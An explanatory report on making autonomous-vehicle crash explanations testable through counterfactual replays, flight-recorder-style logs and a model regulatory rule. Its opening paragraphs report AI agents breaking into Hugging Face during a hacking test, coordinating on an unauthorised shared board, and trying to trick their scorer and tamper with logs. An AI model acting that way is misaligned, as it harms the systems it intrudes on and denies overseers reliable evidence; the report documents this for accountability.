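California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The report must give the date, a short and plain description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model, but it does not have to give a cause.

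Outside investigators examined OpenAI's agents in August 2026, after the agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, a safety research group. They worked at OpenAI for six days in total, according to the opening statement of their report, which beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces.

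The investigators had records of the agents' actions, the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, and the messages they left one another on an unauthorised shared board. In some ways this was better material than the Tempe labels, because it was in plain language and covered goals as well as perceptions. The written reasoning may not match what actually produced the actions. The messages are less open to that doubt, because when one agent posts an instruction and others follow it, the text is part of what happened and investigators can trace its effects.

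The terms of access were much weaker than in an official accident investigation. OpenAI let the investigators in voluntarily and could redact their report, although they stated that the report lacked nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for systematic logs of such incidents and independent investigation of the worst ones.

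The agents had also interfered with the evidence. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent days trying to trick the program that scored them, including by trying to tamper with logs. EU vehicle law requires manufacturers to protect a car's stored data against manipulation, but the Tempe investigators had no reason to suspect that the driving system itself had tried to change the record.

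## How could a regulator demand an explanation that can be checked?

Suppose the road authority orders the company to explain why its car braked late for the pedestrian, and specifies nothing more. The company answers that she stepped out of the dark and that its software could not have recognised her sooner. This answer is short, clear and plausible, but it may be false, and the order gives the authority no way to check.

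*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, addresses this gap. The first two principles are that a system gives evidence or reasons for its output and that the intended reader can understand them. A false explanation can satisfy both, so the third is that the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output. The fourth is that a system operates only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when confidence in its output is high enough. In 2021 researchers were still working out how to measure an explanation's accuracy.

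A plausible explanation can hide a dangerous design. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, imagine a self-driving car at a junction where another car is signalling a right turn. The self-driving car moves off without having the right of way, the other car goes straight on, and they collide. The software may have weighed the risk reasonably, or it may have favoured moving quickly and disregarded the risk. Someone may also have designed it to cause crashes whenever possible, perhaps for insurance fraud. The reasonable design and the crash-causing design come with the same explanation, that moving off would probably not cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal. Two questions are enough to distinguish the three designs.

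| Question | Reasonable | Impatient | Crash-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a different turn signal have made the car stay where it was? | Yes | No | No |
| If it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling, would it have waited? | No | No | Yes, as bait |

An investigator can answer both by running the software in the altered situation, without relying on anyone's account of its reasons.

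### Earlier proposals

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, asked when the law should require an explanation, since producing one takes time and money. They looked at how society and American law treat human decisions and found three conditions: the decision must have affected someone other than the decision-maker, it must be useful to know whether the decision was a mistake, and there must be some reason to suspect that it was. For example, a judge has to give reasons for a sentence, but a gambler who wins at roulette doesn't have to explain the bet. The late-braking car meets all three conditions.

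They recommended holding AI systems, for the time being, to about the same standard as people. They also proposed a way to measure whether an explanation is true. If a lender says that income decided the case, the explanation implies a rule about what would happen at other incomes. Call this rule *e* and the real system *f*. The explanation is faithful for an applicant with data *x* if

*e(x′) = f(x′)*

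for all data *x′* close to *x*. Anyone who can run the system can count how often the two agree.

A regulator can check an explanation only if someone has kept the data, and software stores only what it was designed to store. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) therefore proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal data. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) expected such a recorder to show "exactly why" a robot had made a wrong decision. That may be true of the robots it discusses, which have a separate module for ethical reasoning whose steps an investigator could follow. A log of a neural network's activations is much harder to interpret.

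Winfield, van Maris and colleagues later drafted a standard for the recorder in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot. The draft has a field for each decision and its reason, but this field is optional, as are those for camera images and motor commands. Each record ends with a checksum, a number calculated from the contents, which reveals accidental damage. A company might have a strong motive to alter a record after a fatal crash, and the simple kind of checksum in the draft would not reveal this, because the company could calculate a new one.

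The IEEE, a professional body of engineers, has published a broader standard, IEEE 7001-2021. It sets five levels of transparency for each audience, "from minimally acceptable to stringent", according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, whose audiences are users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For investigators, a robot at level 1 records the scene around it. Level 2 requires a log of sensor readings, commands and movements, level 3 adds the robot's main decisions, and level 4 adds the reasons for them. At level 5 the designers also supply tools for viewing the log.

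The draft defines transparency as honest information, but none of these levels requires anyone to test whether the logged reasons are true. The most helpful function would be the ability to answer questions of the form "what would you do if … ?", which the draft lists for ordinary users at level 4. Accident investigators need it at least as much. A system also complies if it reaches level 1 for a single audience, so a company's claim to comply means little unless the company states the level reached for each audience.

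### Turning an explanation into a prediction

The authority should require the company to make a claim that a test could prove wrong. For example, the company would have to say that the car would have braked 0.5 seconds earlier if the pedestrian had been lit, rather than just say that it was dark. The authority then replays the recorded scene with only that change and measures when the car starts braking.

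Recent research already uses questions of this kind. In *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), an expert asks what would have happened if a pedestrian had been visible earlier, and the researchers turn the question into a run of their traffic model. The predictions can be quite detailed. In one test, Chembu and colleagues ask a driving model whether it could have kept going if a parked truck had drifted half a lane towards it, and have it predict its own position at three moments, half a second apart.

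*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) uses a weaker check, in which a language model judges explanations by comparing them with an expert's description of the scene. This should catch absurd explanations, but a false one that agrees with the expert's description would pass.

In the recorded scene, the half-second delay made the car hit the obstacle at 6.3 metres per second. If the company's claim is true, the car in the lit scene brakes at once and stops in time. Suppose instead that light brings the braking forward by only 0.1 seconds. At the same speed and braking force, the car then covers 8 of its 40 metres before it brakes, and hits the obstacle at

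*√(20² − 2 × 6 × 32) = 4 metres per second*

The dark made the crash slightly worse, but the company's explanation is wrong and the authority has to look for another cause.

One successful replay is not enough, because a company could choose a prediction that is true but useless, such as that the car would not have hit the pedestrian had she stayed at home. The authority should therefore add scenes that the company has not seen. Suppose the company blames darkness alone, and the authority allows an error of 0.1 seconds. The results might look like this:

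| Scene | Predicted delay | Delay in the replay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | The replay reproduces the failure |
| Pedestrian lit | 0 s | 0.05 s | The prediction holds |
| Dark, different pedestrian | 0.5 s | 0.45 s | The prediction holds |
| Dark, car ahead shows its brake lights | 0.5 s | 0 s | The prediction fails |

The network does respond to darkness, but it also responds to other cars' brake lights. This is a case of causal confusion that the company missed or left out.

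Judson and colleagues' tool can check a whole range of scenes at once, such as every scene in which the other car is within a given stretch of road. It translates the program into logic and proves whether the car might ever, or would always, act in a certain way in those scenes. When it finds that the car would not always do so, it returns a counterexample. The researchers acknowledge that this takes far more computation than testing. For a large network that drives from camera images, a regulator would have to rely on a sample of replays.

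### What a replay needs

The car has to store its sensor readings and what its network held in memory for at least several seconds before the crash. The event log the EU requires would not be enough, because it records time only in whole seconds. The draft standard for the ethical black box uses milliseconds.

The company must also keep the exact version of the software, including every parameter of the network. After a crash it will want to fix the fault quickly, and an update could overwrite the evidence. A regulator can also learn from comparing versions. Fortune (2019) also reported Uber's claim that its revised software would have braked for Elaine Herzberg much earlier. That claim is a prediction in the right form, although it changes the software and not the scene. A regulator with the new software and the sensor recordings could have tested it.

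A company that fails the test may object that simulators differ from the road. The authority should therefore first replay the scene unchanged, as a baseline. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) also establishes a baseline before changing any condition. If the simulated car does not brake late in the original scene, the authority can learn nothing from changing the light. The baseline also protects against software that behaves better when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's diesel engines did in emissions tests, because such software would not reproduce the crash.

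Driving world models, a newer kind of simulator, need particular care. They are neural networks that generate video of what a car's camera would see if the car acted differently. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, tested two of them on 186 short scenes in which, for example, another car emerges from a side street. They gave each model the start of the scene and a new path for the camera car. The other car should still have emerged, but the models often left it out because nothing in the start of the scene showed that it was coming. On a scale from 0 (the event is missing) to 1 (the video matches the true outcome), the models scored between 0.24 and 0.38. When the researchers also used the rest of the recording, the scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.70.

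A company that replayed the pedestrian's accident in such a model might get a smooth, realistic video without a pedestrian. Zhang and colleagues changed only the car's speed, over about one second, and had too few pedestrian scenes to report results for them separately. An authority would need accuracy figures for the change in question. It could get these by driving the same type of car towards a dummy on a test track, with and without lighting, and comparing the results with the simulation.

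Finally, someone other than the company has to run the test. Judson and colleagues designed their tool so that an investigator never sees the code and needs to know only what the program's inputs and outputs mean.

### A model demand

The following rule is an illustration built from these sources, with invented deadlines. No authority has proposed it.

1. This duty applies when a vehicle that is driving itself kills someone or injures them badly enough to need medical treatment, or when the authority has other good reason to suspect a dangerous fault.
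2. The manufacturer must name a change to the scene that would have prevented or reduced the harm, and predict in figures what the vehicle would then have done. It must also list every other change it tried, with the results.
3. An independent laboratory replays the recorded scene on the same software version, first unchanged, then with the named change, and then in variations that the manufacturer has not seen. The explanation fails if a result misses the prediction by more than a margin fixed in advance.
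4. The manufacturer must preserve the logs and software at once, hand them over within five days, and explain the failure within 30 days. If it cannot find the cause, it must admit this and report what it tried.
5. The authority receives all the material. The injured person or the family receives the explanation and the test results in plain language.
6. The authority may fine a manufacturer that withholds or falsifies evidence, and may presume that missing records would have counted against it. If no explanation passes the test, the authority may bar the vehicles from the conditions in which the failure occurred.

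The trigger follows the conditions that Doshi-Velez and colleagues identified, and existing crash reports could alert the authority. The presumption about missing records also has a precedent. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that American courts sometimes draw such inferences against the party that could have supplied the information. Barring the vehicles from certain conditions applies the fourth principle of Phillips and colleagues. The rule sets no fine for an honest failure to explain, because a fine would give the company a reason to make up an explanation.

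### Secrecy, cost and safety

A replay reveals what the car does without revealing how the network works, which may ease companies' fears for their trade secrets. Doshi-Velez and colleagues make the same point about loans, where an investigator can find out whether race affected a decision by changing only the race and seeing whether the outcome changes. The laboratory would still have to keep its copy of the software confidential. The Court of Justice has already accepted a similar arrangement for trade secrets under the GDPR.

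Cost is a more serious problem. Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that a duty to explain everything could burden small companies, and point out that nobody needs an explanation of a toaster's decisions. The model demand applies only after serious harm or on real suspicion, and a manufacturer with EU approval will usually have a simulator already. Computing time adds little to the cost. Zhang and colleagues' method took less than two minutes per scene on one graphics processor, although the scenes were very short. The main expense is the recording equipment, which every car must carry because nobody knows in advance which one will crash.

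A duty to explain might also lead manufacturers to choose a system that people can understand over a safer one that they cannot. The replay test reduces this risk because a company can pass with a network that nobody understands, as long as it can predict how the car will behave when the scene changes. A company might still prefer a car whose failures it can predict to one that fails less often but for no apparent reason, so the last clause allows the authority to restrict the less predictable cars but does not require it to.

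### Are good results enough?

A regulator could also judge cars by their safety record instead of requiring explanations. Doshi-Velez and colleagues discuss this alternative with the example of an automatic landing system that has fewer safety incidents than human pilots. Medicine offers strong support for this approach, since regulators approve drugs mainly because trials show that they work and are safe enough, whether or not anyone knows how they work. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without fully understanding how it affects the brain, and many patients would have suffered if doctors had waited for an explanation. Similarly, if a self-driving car killed half as many people as human drivers do, keeping it off the road until engineers understood its network would lead to more deaths.

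This is a good argument for approving such a car, but it is weaker once the car has hit someone. A car with a good average safety record can still have a fault that appears only at dusk, and, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out, statistics cannot establish who was to blame for one decision. The evidence for cars is also usually worse than for drugs. A drug trial can assign patients at random to the drug or a placebo, and the approved drug stays the same afterwards. A driving network may change with every update, and deaths are so rare that a new version could drive for years before there was enough data to judge its safety.

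Drug regulators also collect reports of side effects after approval. If a drug turns out to harm people with kidney disease, they can warn those patients or restrict its use without knowing the mechanism. A replay gives a road authority the same kind of knowledge, because it shows under what conditions the car fails but not how the network produces the failure. The injured pedestrian may not need this knowledge to get compensation, since the manufacturer's reasons are irrelevant under strict product liability. But the authority needs it to decide whether thousands of cars with the same software may drive the next evening.
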